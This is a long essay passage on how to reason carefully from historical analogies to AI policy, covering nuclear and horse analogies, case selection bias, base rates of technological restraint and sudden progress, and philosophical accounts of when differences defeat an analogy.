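Other organisations have similar routines. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, an essay for military planners that shares the book's title, notes that the US Army's planning process already separates facts from assumptions. A NASA outline on the uses of history includes all five lists. That shows the steps are practical, but not that they improve decisions.

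### Agreeing on a slogan without agreeing on its meaning

During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American supporters of war with Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, tested what people took this to mean. On the two days after the war began, they asked 122 psychology students in Los Angeles to assume the comparison was right, whether or not they agreed with it. The students then had to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush.

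Only 42 students gave a usable set of answers. Nearly all the disagreement among them was about the American side.

| | United States in 1991 matched with wartime United States | United States in 1991 matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Most people matched the leader and the country as a pair, but they disagreed about which pair to choose. That choice also affected how they filled other roles. Of the students who matched America with wartime America and had an answer for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. Of those who matched America with Britain, none chose Britain again for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France.

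In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but with different emphases. When the history stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, students who kept leader and country together chose Roosevelt and America over Churchill and Britain by 11 to 1. When it stressed Churchill and Britain, they chose Churchill and Britain by 11 to 2. Two of the histories were written to separate leader from country, for instance by stressing Churchill's leadership and America's contribution, but students mostly still kept the pairs together.

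The difference could matter for policy. Britain declared war when Hitler invaded Poland, whereas Roosevelt's America supplied arms to the Allies and did not fight until Japan attacked it. Two people could agree that Saddam was Hitler and still disagree about whether the United States should fight or only send arms. Spellman and Holyoak did not ask the students about policy, so the link to policy is an inference. Their results also come from the minority who could fill in the roles. At least 39 of the first 122 students named nobody for Bush, although the comparison was widely reported in the news.

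The claim that "AI is like nuclear weapons" is at least as ambiguous. It points towards a government programme if an AI company corresponds to the Manhattan Project, but towards licensing, inspection and liability for accidents if the company corresponds to the operator of a nuclear power station. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed match uranium with advanced computer chips, which governments can track and restrict. But nothing in the nuclear case corresponds closely to a finished model, which is a file that anyone can copy once its owner releases it.

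### How much similarity each use needs

Hatz argues that many writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons do not need the two to be closely alike, because they draw from nuclear history concepts, warnings, or a wider sense of what governments might consider. This answers critics, who often reject the analogy because AI is software with thousands of uses and a bomb is a weapon. Copying a policy requires a closer likeness. Arguments about AI risk also commonly use analogies to predict and persuade, which are not on Hatz's list of uses.

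| Use | Nuclear example | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Deterrence between rivals who can each do the other great damage | Little; the concept has to describe something in the target |
| Warning | Spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project | The cause of the failure must also be present in the target |
| Wider options | Statesmen seriously discussed international control of the bomb | Little, beyond comparably high stakes |
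| Policy template | An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Close; the conditions that made the policy work must hold |
| Prediction | Rival AI powers will avoid war, as the nuclear powers did | Close; the mechanism must carry over, and so must whatever could block it |
| Persuasion | A picture of Hiroshima in an article about AI | None to move an audience; as much as the conclusion needs if the argument is to be sound |

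Hatz is right that people can learn from comparing unlike things, but warnings need more similarity than the review suggests. One of its warnings comes from Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite tight security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. This is persuasive only if ideas would leak from an AI project as they did from Los Alamos. Another kind of warning does depend on a difference, because it applies when a policy worked in the nuclear case but AI lacks the conditions that made it work. Giving that warning still requires knowing what those conditions were.

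The sample also favours Hatz's conclusion. The review left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so it probably would have missed a writer who studied nuclear history and found nothing that applied to AI.

People can also start with an undemanding use of a precedent and slip into a demanding one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other if each could destroy the other in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", the threat of sabotage by rivals deters each country from trying to dominate the world with AI. The concept clearly describes a possible standoff. Predicting that it will keep the peace also requires that rivals can see what the others are building, can damage it, and will believe each other's threats.

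An analogy needs less similarity to persuade than to serve any other purpose, which is one reason to distrust persuasion. Gentner and Smith (2012) describe a dispute over a judge's order that Microsoft include another company's version of the Java software with Windows. One objector asked whether every six-pack of Coke should come with a can of Pepsi. People can drink Pepsi without buying Coke, whereas software for Windows has to run on Windows, yet the question is funny and seems to settle the matter. The Strategist cites a study in which historical analogies raised support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. An effect of that size could decide a close vote, but it isn't evidence that the analogies were good.

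### From horses to a testable claim

"What happened to horses will happen to workers" is a prediction, so it needs a mechanism. Owners gave up their horses when a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. Jones's point that engines improved steadily does not explain why that happened. For much of the nineteenth century, engines created work for horses, because railways needed them to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses collapsed after trucks and tractors took over their remaining jobs and there was no new kind of work for them to move into.

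Suppose a bookkeeper needs $15 an hour to live on, and AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $5. No employer who can use the AI has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than $5 for the same work. The bookkeeper can still look for a job that AI does badly or only at a much higher cost. The horse mechanism applies to people only if very few such jobs are left. Economists sometimes reply that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, meaning that it makes economic sense to leave some tasks to them even if AI is better at everything. That may be true, but it guarantees only that their work will be worth something. It may still be worth less than they need to live on, just as a horse in 1950 could still pull a plough, but often not for enough to cover its feed.

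Neustadt and May's first three lists, of what is known, unclear and presumed, help to locate the disagreement. We know that AI can already do some paid tasks for less than people charge. The cost of having machines do the rest, especially physical work, is unclear. Anyone who uses the horse analogy presumes that people will not find enough new work that machines cannot do more cheaply.

The slogan then becomes a claim such as "If machines can do nine-tenths of paid work for less than people can live on, the share of adults in paid work will fall by at least half within twenty years." The figures are placeholders, and someone who believes the analogy should replace them with their own. The claim would be refuted if machines reached that point and most adults kept their jobs, perhaps because patients want human nurses or because voters reserve some work for people. If machines never reach that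 point, the forecast that people drew from the mechanism will have failed, but not the mechanism itself.

A test that can't be applied until machines have taken over nine-tenths of paid work is useless to anyone who has to decide now. An earlier sign is whether people or AI do new kinds of work. The presumption behind the analogy looks weaker if employers keep hiring people for most of this work at decent pay, and stronger if they give it to AI from the start. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because horses also gained new work from the railways before they lost nearly all of it.

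### Barnett's objection

A more basic objection is that people should not argue from analogy at all. *analogy bank for ai safety* refers readers who want to know how analogies mislead to Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who dislikes most of the analogies used in debates about AI risk. Barnett thinks they suggest that there is a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when there isn't one. One of his examples compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still attack its owner as an adult. He asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee shows that a careful upbringing can fail, but not that it is likely to fail with AI, and Barnett suspects that people choose the animal that suits their conclusion. He accepts analogies for explaining an idea, and sees some value in past cases if someone gathers all the relevant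 ones. Otherwise he wants detailed arguments about AI itself.

Avoiding comparisons altogether is hard. Barnett offered a picture of AI systems that people shape to fill human roles in society, and at least one critic saw a comparison with children in it. Barnett had said that it was a picture, not an argument. But his expectation that current trends will continue also relies on a comparison, because it assumes that later AI systems will resemble today's.

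The better reply is to ask why the two animals differ. People have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, whereas someone who raises a chimpanzee affects what it learns but not the dispositions it inherits. The choice between animals then becomes a question about whether training changes what an AI model is disposed to do, or only how it behaves in situations like those it met in training. Researchers can test this by checking whether models still behave well in unfamiliar situations or when they seem to be unobserved.

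Barnett could answer that the tests now provide all the evidence, so the argument no longer needs the animals. In that example he would be mostly right. The horse analogy is harder to replace, because nobody can run a trial in which machines do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. The history of horses is at least evidence that the mechanism has operated once on a large scale, after a long period in which engines had made horses more useful.

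## Choosing cases without choosing the answer

The working horse is only one case, and anyone who wants to know how often machines displace the people or animals whose work they take over needs more. The way people look for those cases can determine the answer in advance. Horses come to mind because their numbers collapsed. A fair set would also include animals and trades that machines threatened but did not replace, which are harder to think of because nothing dramatic happened to them.

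### Why people overlook good precedents

The story of the general and the fortress comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Few students applied it to the tumour problem without a hint, and two of the experiments suggest that this wasn't simply because they had forgotten it. In one, students memorised the story along with two irrelevant ones. With a hint, they could recall the right story and apply it, but far fewer did so without one. In the other, students tried the tumour problem, read the story, and then tried the problem again. Even with the problem fresh in their minds, they used the story much less often than students who got a hint.

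*The Structure and Function of Spontaneous Analogising in Domain-Based Problem Solving*, by Bearman, Ball and Ormerod, reports that other kinds of help did little to increase people's unprompted use of a story. Researchers had tried showing people a diagram of the solution, stating its principle in words, and presenting the story again while they worked. Reading two stories with the same structure is more promising. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) followed up earlier evidence that people who read several examples may form a general rule, which they can apply to a new problem more successfully than any single example.

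Expertise also helps, but mainly within the expert's own field. Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues (2021), in *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices*, asked people what a floating balloon is like and why. A balloon floats because it is less dense than the air around it, and differences in density also drive much of the movement of the Earth's plates. Expert geoscientists tended to give examples with the same cause unprompted. Nonscientists and scientists from other fields did so more often when the instructions asked for a shared cause. The geoscientists needed that prompt too when the principle came from outside geoscience. Someone looking for AI precedents should therefore ask "What else has happened for this reason?" rather than "What does this remind me of?"

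Bearman and colleagues also found evidence that people do better outside the laboratory. They recorded 64 management students and academics discussing business cases in small groups. The groups produced about four analogies an hour, most of them based on relations rather than appearance, and the students did about as well as the academics. But the recordings can't show how many better analogies nobody thought of, so a group may reason well about its precedents and still have a poor sample of them.

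### Missed analogies and spurious ones

Measuring what people miss requires an experiment with a known right answer. In *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) gave two stories to 199 business students and eight large language models (LLMs). One was the story of the doctor and the rays, and the other used dolphins to illustrate *survivorship bias*, which is drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. In the usual dolphin story, swimmers report that dolphins pushed them to shore, but those pushed out to sea never report anything.

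Each student then worked on one of two business problems. One was a factory's supply problem, which could be solved by splitting up the deliveries and having them converge, like the rays. The other was a personnel problem that involved survivorship bias. Only some students got a hint that they could use one of the stories. The models tried both problems with and without the hint, 16 times each, for a total of 512 trials.

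Two measures describe how well they chose. *Recall* is the share of the occasions when a story fitted the problem on which the solver used it. *Precision* is the share of the occasions when a solver used a story on which it fitted. These are the counts for students who got no hint:

| Story | Did it fit the problem? | Said they used it | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rays | Yes | 3 | 45 |
| Rays | No | 4 | 55 |
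| Dolphins | Yes | 13 | 46 |
| Dolphins | No | 0 | 48 |

Across the two stories, students used a story 20 times and were right 16 times, a precision of 80%. But a story fitted 107 times, so they usually missed it, and their recall was only 15%. With a hint, their precision was between 70% and 75% and their recall between 20% and 40%.

With the hint, nearly all the models had a recall of about 1.0, so they hardly ever missed a story that fitted. This recall is not very impressive, because a solver who claimed to use both stories on every problem would also have perfect recall, with a precision of about 0.5. Many of the models were too ready to find an analogy, and some of their errors were persuasive. For the personnel problem, models reasoned that the doctor had divided one strong ray into several weak ones, so the company should replace its single training programme with a different one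 for each department. This idea is coherent but has nothing to do with survivorship bias.

The models included GPT-4 and o3-mini, which are much less capable than today's systems. When given a hint, the models that reasoned step by step were already nearly as precise as the students, so the gap may since have closed. The students were also beginners, and experienced historians might miss less. It still seems sensible to divide the work as Sen and colleagues suggest, with a model listing many candidate precedents and people checking whether the cause in each one also operates in the target. Sen and colleagues also suggest that people and models could search separately and then compare their results, so that people do not lose the skill.

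A longer list of cases from a language model isn't necessarily fairer, because models learn mostly from what people have written, and people write more about some outcomes than others.

### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because of how they ended is called *selection on the outcome*. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how this can affect a conclusion, using economic growth in developing countries as her main example. Scholars who wanted to explain it often studied five successes: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments had tightly controlled workers and unions while the economy grew quickly. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour contributes to growth.

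Studying only successes, such as fast-growing countries, shows what they have in common but not whether slow-growing countries have it too. Geddes therefore scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, using US government reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. She used r², which measures the share of the differences in growth associated with differences in repression.

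| Countries compared | r² |
|---|---|
| Seven in East Asia | 0.56 |
| The wider sample of developing countries | 0.07 |
| Only those at least as advanced as South Korea | 0.01 |

A specialist on East Asia would have found a strong relationship that almost disappears in the wider sample, even without choosing countries for their growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa and 2.2% in Latin America, so choosing the region meant choosing mostly successes. People who study AI precedents can make the same mistake by taking all their cases from the technologies they know best.

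Geddes did not claim to have proved that repression has no effect, because other differences between the countries might be hiding one. She retested three well-known studies in all and reports that the conclusions of each changed when she chose cases without regard to their outcomes. One of the three, Theda Skocpol's work on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, had already included contrasting cases such as Prussia and Japan, where no revolution happened.

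Cases that all have the same outcome are still useful for some purposes. For example, one case of growth without labour repression shows that growth does not require it. But in a later article, *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney warn that qualitative researchers need to worry about selection bias even when they don't want to generalise. They add that arguments about this bias can stall because people disagree about what the outcome is.

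The problem has come up in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, drew lessons from the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry and, more briefly, from examples such as seat belts and building codes. It argued for transparency partly on the grounds that tobacco companies had suppressed research on the harm their products did. Some commenters on a draft objected that the cases mostly described policies that had worked rather than ones that had failed.

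The tobacco case shows that secrecy can do great harm, but not how much a disclosure law would help. To learn that, one would also need to study industries that had to disclose their research and still caused great harm, and industries that kept their research private and didn't cause great harm.

### How missing records change the answer

A researcher who counts every case on record can still get the wrong answer if one outcome leaves fewer records than the other. Suppose scientists propose 40 dangerous technologies over a century. Governments and companies pursue 30 of them and hold back the other 10. Records survive for 90% of the pursued technologies, because factories, products and accidents leave traces, but for only 30% of those held back.

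| Cases counted | Held back | Pursued | Share held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 technologies | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Those with surviving records | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| A list made up only of restraint | 3 | 0 | 100% |

A historian who reads everything that survives will conclude that people hold back one dangerous technology in ten, when the true figure is one in four. Having more cases would not correct the error. If there were 4,000 technologies and records survived at the same rates, the historian would find records of 3,000, of which 300 were held back, which is still 10%.

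The error in a historian's estimate of how often people hold back technologies depends on how often records of restraint survive compared with records of pursuit. Suppose people held back 10 technologies and pursued 30, and records survive for 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. The historian would find 3 technologies held back and 27 pursued, so the rate of restraint would appear to be 10% when it was really 25%. If records survived for 60% of the technologies held back, the historian would find 6 out of 33, or 18%. Anyone who knew both survival rates could recover the original counts by dividing 3 by 0.3 and 27 by 0.9, but in practice nobody knows these rates.

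The last row shows the opposite mistake. Someone who wants to prove that restraint is possible might search only for examples of it and find the same three cases. Those cases would show that restraint has happened, but not how often.

### Whether people have held back profitable technologies

People who think nobody can stop or slow AI often say that no society has ever given up a technology that offered great wealth or power. One clear counterexample would refute that claim. The research group AI Impacts has collected candidates in *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and investigated three in detail.

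The first is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. AI Impacts estimates it could be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the necessary experiments. The second is nuclear power, which Italy turned against in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided to abandon in 2011. The third is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, where ethics rules slowed research that might have saved many lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

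These cases are evidence against "never", but they are not equally relevant to AI companies. Most of the benefit of geoengineering would go to the world as a whole, so nobody had to give up large private profits to forgo it. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because utilities could have sold the electricity, but in many places its high cost was also a reason not to build it.

The list does not show how often restraint happens, because the researchers were looking for cases of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that they found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, and then chose promising ones. That method makes sense for studying how restraint happens. But the project is also meant to find out under what circumstances concern about other people's safety or about ethics can overcome a large incentive, and Geddes's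 objection applies to that question too. Local opposition helped to stop nuclear plants in some countries, but to judge how much it mattered, researchers would also need to look at countries where people protested and the government built the plants anyway. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three finished studies, and these lessons are best read as hypotheses to test on such cases.

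Matthijs Maas, who also collected analogies for AI, has made a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases by his count. Many still need investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built but rarely hear about those that were never built. One of these was Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When people do hear of an abandoned technology, they may also assume that it would never have worked.

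This is the bias in the worked example, and Maas is probably right that it exists. But his list is biased in the other direction, because it covers much more than deliberate restraint. It includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that nobody invented for thousands of years, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as risky. It also includes electric cars, which Maas says lost to petrol cars around 1900 partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries may explain the loss at least as well. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate. AI Impacts counts a case only if someone gave up substantial value out of concern about harms that would not fall directly on them. Most of these cases would probably fail that narrower test.

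The evidence supports only the conclusion that people have sometimes held back valuable technologies, partly out of concern about harm to others. Lost records make restraint look rarer than it was, while searching for examples of it and defining it loosely make it look more common. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't use these lists of cases to estimate the probability that people will hold back AI.

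### How often progress jumps

Another disputed question is whether AI will improve gradually or make a sudden leap that leaves little time to respond. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps in the history of other technologies. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years it took leaves a jump of 95 years.

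AI Impacts called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years ahead of the trend, and *robust* if a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend. Of 38 trends, 20 (53%) had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

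The 32% can't be used as the chance that a technology will make a great leap, because the researchers were looking for jumps when they collected their trends. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions. Many came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora and from a reward they offered for examples, and others came from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They warn that the results are "heavily skewed" towards jumps. They also set aside many suggestions because they had not found the data. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound, although it may have missed jumps in trends that it followed for only a short period.

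*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used a fairer sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably were not thinking about sudden jumps. The post classed 12 of them (24%) as having made a big jump. Perhaps a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules. The post's measurements are less reliable than AI Impacts', however, because they are mostly judgements based on reading Wikipedia articles. The difference between 32% and 8% therefore can't all be put down to how the two projects chose their cases, though that probably explains a good part of it.

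The result also depends on what counts as a jump. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship had eleven jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress if one assumes that progress was linear or exponential, but none if one fits a steeper, hyperbolic curve. One reader of the LessWrong post made a more basic objection, that a graph may look smooth to historians while the effects are sudden for the people who have to respond. Large ships improved gradually in Europe, for example, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Someone who worries that governments will not have time to react to AI may care more about that kind of suddenness, which neither project measured.

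### The reference class problem

Even a researcher who samples cases fairly has to choose which class of events to sample from. Every event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another. This is the *reference class problem*. AI is a kind of software, a technology with many uses, a possible weapon, and something experts have warned about. Each description suggests a different set of past cases and probably a different base rate. The figures on sudden progress show how much the choice of class can matter.

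| What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Trends in AI Impacts' collection with any jump of ten years or more | 53% |
| Trends in that collection with a large, robust jump | 32% |
| Technologies on the Wikipedia list with a big jump | 24% |
| Technologies on that list with a large, robust jump (a guess) | 8% |
| New data points in AI Impacts' trends that were large, robust jumps | 1.4% |
| Large, robust jumps per trend per year in AI Impacts' collection | 0.1% |

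All of these figures describe the history of technology, and the highest is more than 500 times the lowest, mostly because they measure different things. The 32% covers the whole period for which AI Impacts had data, which for some trends was centuries. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large, robust jump in the next ten years would be about 1%. A writer could quote the first number to alarm people or the last to reassure them, and both come from the same research.

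How broadly a technology is defined also matters. In a reply to the LessWrong post, someone involved in the AI Impacts project pointed out that robotics is a broad category and condoms a narrow one. A broad category contains many technologies, so it has more chances to include a jump. The post's author checked this and found that big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow categories, at 24%, while medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones, at 29% against 10%. With 50 technologies, such differences could easily be chance. The author then raised the estimate for AI to about 30%, and admitted having no principled method for the change.

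Whether restraint looks common also depends on what we count. Maas says that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, so restraint was the usual outcome among national programmes. But if each technology is one case, the atomic bomb counts as one that people built. Counting programmes is more useful for predicting whether a particular country will give up on advanced AI, while counting technologies is more useful for predicting whether anyone will build it.

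The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice for life insurance, where there are millions of cases, but the narrow classes for advanced AI are nearly empty. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in chess or image recognition, but these were the only two trends in AI itself that it examined, which is too few to rely on. Wider classes contain more cases, but those cases are less like AI. No formula determines how much similarity to give up for more cases. The best a checker can do is to use several defensible classes and publish the result for each. The choice of class matters little if the results agree, but if they differ, the argument depends on why one class is better, and whoever makes the argument should say so.

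### A procedure for gathering cases

The most important step is to write down the rule for including cases before looking at how any of them ended. But Gisselquist observes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and working out the comparison afterwards. The rule should define what counts as a case, the period covered, and where to look, but it must not mention the outcome. A rule for the question about restraint might read: "Any technology proposed to a national government between 1945 and 2000 that its supporters expected to bring great economic or military gains, and that at least one scientific body warned could cause mass harm."

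A separate rule should define the outcome. For example, a technology might count as held back if no one deployed it within twenty years of the proposal, even though tests had suggested it would work and be affordable. This rule would exclude many projects that failed for technical reasons. Geddes similarly left out communist countries because the theory applied only to capitalist and mixed economies. She also left out countries that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war, because war would affect their growth. She stated these reasons, so readers could disagree with them.

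Where you look for cases matters as much as the rule for choosing them. Histories of technology mostly cover what people built. Budget requests, patent applications and the minutes of advisory committees are better sources because they were written before anyone knew the outcome. Technologies that the government later dropped should appear in them about as often as those it funded, though secret programmes will still be missing. If there are too many cases to study, Geddes recommends taking a random sample.

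The next step is to search for contrary cases as hard as for supporting ones. For each technology that people held back, a checker can look for a similar one that they pursued, and ask what made the difference. It helps to give part of the search to someone who expects the opposite answer. The checker can also use a language model to find cases, as long as the request covers both outcomes and someone verifies each one. The experiments on recall suggest asking for cases with the same cause, such as "When did a government give up a weapon because its own scientists objected?", as well as cases about computers or bombs. Cases found this way can help explain how an outcome came about, but they should count towards the base rate only if they also meet the original rule.

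Finally, the checker should publish every case considered and the reason for each exclusion. AI Impacts did part of this by listing suggestions that it had not used. The checker should take special care with exclusions for lack of data, because data may be missing more often for one outcome than for the other. In the worked example, suppose the historian finds a committee's list of all 40 proposals but can learn what happened to only 30, including 3 that people held back. If people pursued all of the missing 10, the share held back is 3 out of 40, or 7.5%. If they held back all 10, it is 13 out of 40, or 32.5%. The true figure of 25% lies within that range but is well above the 10% calculated from the surviving records alone.

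Someone can still try several selection rules in private and publish the one that gives the answer they want. Dating the rule and showing it to a critic before the search begins makes this harder, but detecting deliberate selection takes other checks too. Once the list of cases is fixed, the checker can decide how much weight to give each one in a forecast. Weighting them earlier would let people reintroduce the preferences that the rule was meant to keep out.

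## Deciding which differences defeat an analogy

A past case can meet a fair selection rule and still be a poor guide to AI, because something about AI may block whatever produced the earlier outcome. Neustadt and May asked officials to list likenesses and differences, but a list of differences doesn't refute an analogy by itself, since any two things differ in countless ways. The philosopher Nelson Goodman similarly thought it was empty to call two things alike until someone said in what respect. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take his complaint seriously in *Respects for Similarity* and cite an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar when the context was pets than when they had no context.

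The comparison of the Earth with the Moon showed that counting similarities and differences doesn't solve the problem. Even an exact logical match can be irrelevant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "has the same colour as" works logically for swans just as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do.

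### Bartha's two conditions

The philosopher Paul Bartha's *articulation model* sets two conditions for a good analogy. The first, *prior association*, requires whoever uses the analogy to state a clear connection, within the source case, between the outcome and the features that the two cases share. The second, *potential for generalisation*, requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. An analogy fails this second condition if there is a *critical* difference, meaning that the target lacks something the connection depended on.

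British courts have applied much the same test. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer could have foreseen that carelessness would hurt someone, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended this principle to a firm whose careless repairs had made a lift collapse, because the differences between lifts and ginger beer had no bearing on the duty to take care. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane. Unlike the customer, he had been able to examine the crane and even knew about the defects, and that difference was enough to defeat the analogy.

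Bartha does not require the connection to be causal. When Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause linking these properties to attraction by points, but in the laboratory they all occurred together so reliably that his prediction was reasonable. Historical precedents for AI rarely come with correlations that strong, so in practice people who use them have to name a mechanism.

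Whether a difference is critical also depends on the conclusion. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a heat engine to a waterfall. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, show how carefully he matched the two. A waterfall's power depends on how much water falls and how far, and an engine's power depends on how much heat passes through it and on the difference in temperature. They also warn that in a connected system of matches like this, one significant failure can invalidate the whole analogy.

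Carnot's analogy did have a serious flaw. Water is conserved as it falls, but an engine turns some of its heat into work. This difference defeats the inference that as much heat leaves the engine as enters it, but not the inference that producing power requires a temperature difference. Carnot also asked whether a drop from 100 to 50 degrees Celsius gives as much power as one from 50 to 0. By modern theory, an ideal engine turns about 13% of the heat into work in the first case and 15% in the second, so equal drops do not give equal power. The analogy was right about one conclusion and wrong about two others, so a checker should test each conclusion separately.

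### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that an inference from one case to another is good only if some particular fact, which he calls the *fact of analogy*, covers both. In 1610, Galileo reported that points of light appeared on the dark part of the Moon, grew, and joined the advancing sunlit area. Sunrise lights mountain tops on Earth in the same way, so he concluded that the Moon had mountains. Norton points out that Galileo hardly needed the Earth for this and could have used a head turning towards a lantern, which lights the tip of the nose first. The fact of analogy was that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the Moon as they do elsewhere.

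Engineers find out how far such a fact extends by measuring. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum through friction with the wall and also loses heat to the wall. The *Reynolds analogy* treats these as the same process, which gives the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. It took measurements, rather than a comparison of likenesses and differences, to show that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but wrong for liquids and for smooth flow.

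Norton also thinks that general warnings about false analogies are little help to people who lack the facts. A careful physicist in the early nineteenth century would still have inferred that light needs a medium to travel through, as sound does.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule, but objects that people often discover the shared fact only at the end. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. Someone who doesn't know the general result that covers both cases can still sensibly guess from this that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

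In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) replies that he was explaining what makes an inference good, not how people arrive at one. He says an inference from analogy is a fallacy if the supposed fact of analogy is false. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that the separate lines in the light from hydrogen came from vibrations like those of a violin string. The lines come from quantum jumps, so on Norton's view nothing supported Stoney's inference, however reasonable it seemed at the time.

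This disagreement affects how much weight to give an AI precedent that passes Bartha's test. His conditions let through any analogy whose critical difference nobody has found yet, and nobody knows much about the most advanced future AI. An analogy that passes deserves further investigation, but its conclusion may still be improbable. Norton's standard is stricter, and people can rarely show that an analogy meets it before the predicted event happens. It makes sense to use Bartha's conditions to identify the facts an argument needs, then investigate those facts, as Norton advises.

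### Four questions about each difference

A checker can put the following questions to every difference on the list:

1. Does it touch the mechanism that produced the outcome?
2. Does it weaken the conclusion or strengthen it?
3. How large is it?
4. Could a change of policy remove it?

The question about the mechanism comes from Bartha and lets us dismiss most differences. The question about direction is needed because people tend to assume that differences always weaken an analogy. In 1993 McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and therefore less like Antarctica than it is now. But cold makes life harder, so this difference makes the argument stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today.

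The size of a difference matters because a difference can affect a mechanism without stopping it. Unlike horses, human workers can retrain, but this protects them only if they can do so faster than machines take over the new jobs.

People choose many of the differences between human institutions and can change them through policy. This is rarely possible in the natural sciences, where the differences are usually physical, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere. Governments could make advanced chips easier to trace, for instance, which would make them a little more like uranium. When a policy could remove a difference, we can conclude only that AI could follow the precedent if someone adopted that policy, not that anyone will adopt it.

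### What made aviation safe

One argument is that civil aviation became safe by investigating its accidents, so AI can too. Flying did become much safer. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of how airlines learn from near misses, reports 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, a 3,000-mile flight would have about a 1 in 330 chance of a fatal accident. The review, on an LSE blog, says that the risk has fallen decade after decade as managers, operators and engineers analysed their errors and learned from them.

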